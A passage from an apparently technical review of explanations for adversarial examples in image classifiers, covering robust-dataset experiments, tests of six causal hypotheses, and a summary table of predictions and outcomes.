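4. Label the result "frog" and add it to the new dataset.

The new image should contain the frog features that the robust network uses. Any other features come mostly from the starting image, which is equally likely to show a truck or a cat, so they should not predict the label. As a control, the researchers built a second dataset the same way using an ordinary network.

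A network became considerably more robust after ordinary training on the robust dataset, but not after ordinary training on the control. Both datasets came from the same photographs and procedure, so this is good evidence that the choice of features affects robustness, though the size of the improvement from the robust dataset is less certain.

Li and colleagues tested a model trained on a robust dataset and measured only 12.4% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation size of 4/255. Accuracy was 14.4% under PGD with 1,000 steps, a weaker attack, so attack strength explains little of the shortfall. Without random flips and crops during training, accuracy fell to 4.3%. Li and colleagues then built another robust dataset and trained a model on it with contrastive learning, which needs no labels, followed by a linear classifier. Its accuracy under attack was only 0.2%. They conclude that vulnerability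 comes from the model as well as the data.

Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment at several budgets on CIFAR-10, using targeted PGD:

| Training | No attack | 3/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.1% | 3.7% | 0.7% |
| Ordinary, on the control dataset | 81.5% | 3.4% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary, on the robust dataset | 84.5% | 42.2% | 2.0% |
| Adversarial | 87.8% | 83.2% | 61.6% |

Training on the robust dataset gives about half the accuracy of adversarial training at 3/255, but no more than the control at 8/255. Accuracy falls steeply and is already down to 9.3% at 5/255. Li and colleagues' 12.4% at 4/255 fits between these figures, although the attacks differed. On SVHN, the network trained on the robust dataset kept 12.7% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 63.2% for adversarial training.

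Few of the successful attacks at 8/255 had low transfer scores, so adversarial bugs are probably not the main cause of this gap. Crawford and colleagues then applied the dataset-building procedure again, using the network trained on the robust dataset, to see which features it had learned. If that network relied on robust features, the resulting images should visibly resemble the class of their new labels. Most looked like their starting images with faint changes, much like those in the control dataset. This is a visual judgement of example images, but it agrees with the transfer scores. The network seems to have learned non-robust features even though its training dataset was meant to exclude them.

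This fits Crawford and colleagues' view that robust features are built from non-robust ones. A visible frog outline, for example, consists of many small edges and textures. Adversarial training forces a network to combine many of them, so an attacker has to change most of the outline. Ordinary training on the same picture lets the network rely on a few, which a small perturbation can reverse.

On this view, a dataset cannot specify how a network should combine the patterns in it, so filtering the data will never fully replace adversarial training. The original prediction then weakens to the claim that the data influence which features a network learns but do not determine them. However, this revision came after the result. It would gain support if researchers could predict from a robust dataset which small patterns a new network will rely on, and then confirm the prediction by attacking those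 patterns.

### Several hypotheses under one attack

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tests six hypotheses with controlled changes to the model or the data. All the tests use the one-step fast gradient sign method.

One experiment reduced the weights of MNIST networks to weaken the effect that Goodfellow and colleagues describe. No setting consistently improved accuracy under attack, but networks with smaller weights were clearly less confident in their wrong answers. Smaller weights make a network's output change less when its input changes, but they don't necessarily make the network less linear, so the experiment tests only part of the linear explanation.

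In another experiment, a network's class probabilities did not have to add up to 1. The network became less confident under attack. It was more accurate than an ordinary network against perturbations below about 0.1 and less accurate against larger ones.

Networks that used similarity to stored patterns instead of a final linear layer kept much more accuracy under attack. This result is promising but uncertain, because a similarity score can become almost flat far from its stored patterns, and a one-step gradient-based attack may then miss adversarial examples.

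Two other experiments changed the training set. Removing CIFAR-10 images that ten small networks always misclassified made a larger network more robust than removing the same number at random. The paper's explanation is that such images force a network to stretch its class regions, but some may simply be mislabeled. On MNIST, networks trained on more digit classes were easier to fool, even when the number of training images stayed the same. Superposition predicts this because more classes must share the same space, but extra classes also give the attacker more wrong answers to aim for.

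The last experiment compared three tasks with eleven classes each. The easiest to defend used images of random noise, with each class covering its own brightness range. The hardest used photo-editing styles as classes, so two pictures of the same scene could belong to different classes. Ordinary ImageNet categories were in between. Robustness rose with the ratio of the distance between classes to the distance within them, and it fell when the brightness ranges overlapped.

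The overlap test meets the paper's own standard, which is that researchers should check that robustness falls when they make the proposed cause worse, as well as that it improves after a repair. The second check is not enough alone because the repair may have changed something else. The paper concludes that geometry is the more direct cause and that statistical factors magnify the problem. Its evidence supports an influence of class geometry, but the attack was too weak to justify ranking the causes.

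### Predictions and outcomes

In the table, "partly" means a prediction held under some tested conditions and failed under others. The researchers who proposed an explanation often tested its predictions themselves.

| Explanation | Advance prediction | Outcome | Conditions where it held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little data | More data narrows the gap between ordinary and robust accuracy | Partly | Adversarial training; realistic attacks |
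| Non-robust features | A new network can learn the true classes from relabelled attacks | Held | Ordinary PGD attacks |
| Non-robust features | A dataset without them produces robust networks | Partly | CIFAR-10 at 3/255, but not at 8/255 |
| Adversarial bugs | Some attacks teach a new network almost nothing about the target class | Held | Attacks built to fool only one network |
| Wrong labels | Removing them makes networks robust | Failed on image datasets | Wrong labels explain nearly all the vulnerability only in artificial data, such as black and white squares |
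| Excessive linearity | Less linear models are safer | Mostly failed | Some radial kernel machines |
| Superposition | More features per dimension make a network easier to fool | Partly | Toy networks, but not the last layer of a vision transformer |
| High dimension | Images with more pixels need less change per pixel | Held | Photographs at several resolutions, though other explanations predict this too |
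| Tilted boundaries | Tilting a boundary creates vulnerability without lowering accuracy | Held | Linear classifiers on MNIST |
| Oversized class regions | More robust networks have class regions of lower dimension | Held | 18 CIFAR-10 networks tested by Salvatore and colleagues, using one measure of dimension |
| Errors under noise | The error rate under noise gives the distance to the nearest adversarial example | Held | Ordinary and noise-trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet |
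| Overly robust features | Training against large perturbations makes networks miss real changes of class | Held | MNIST |
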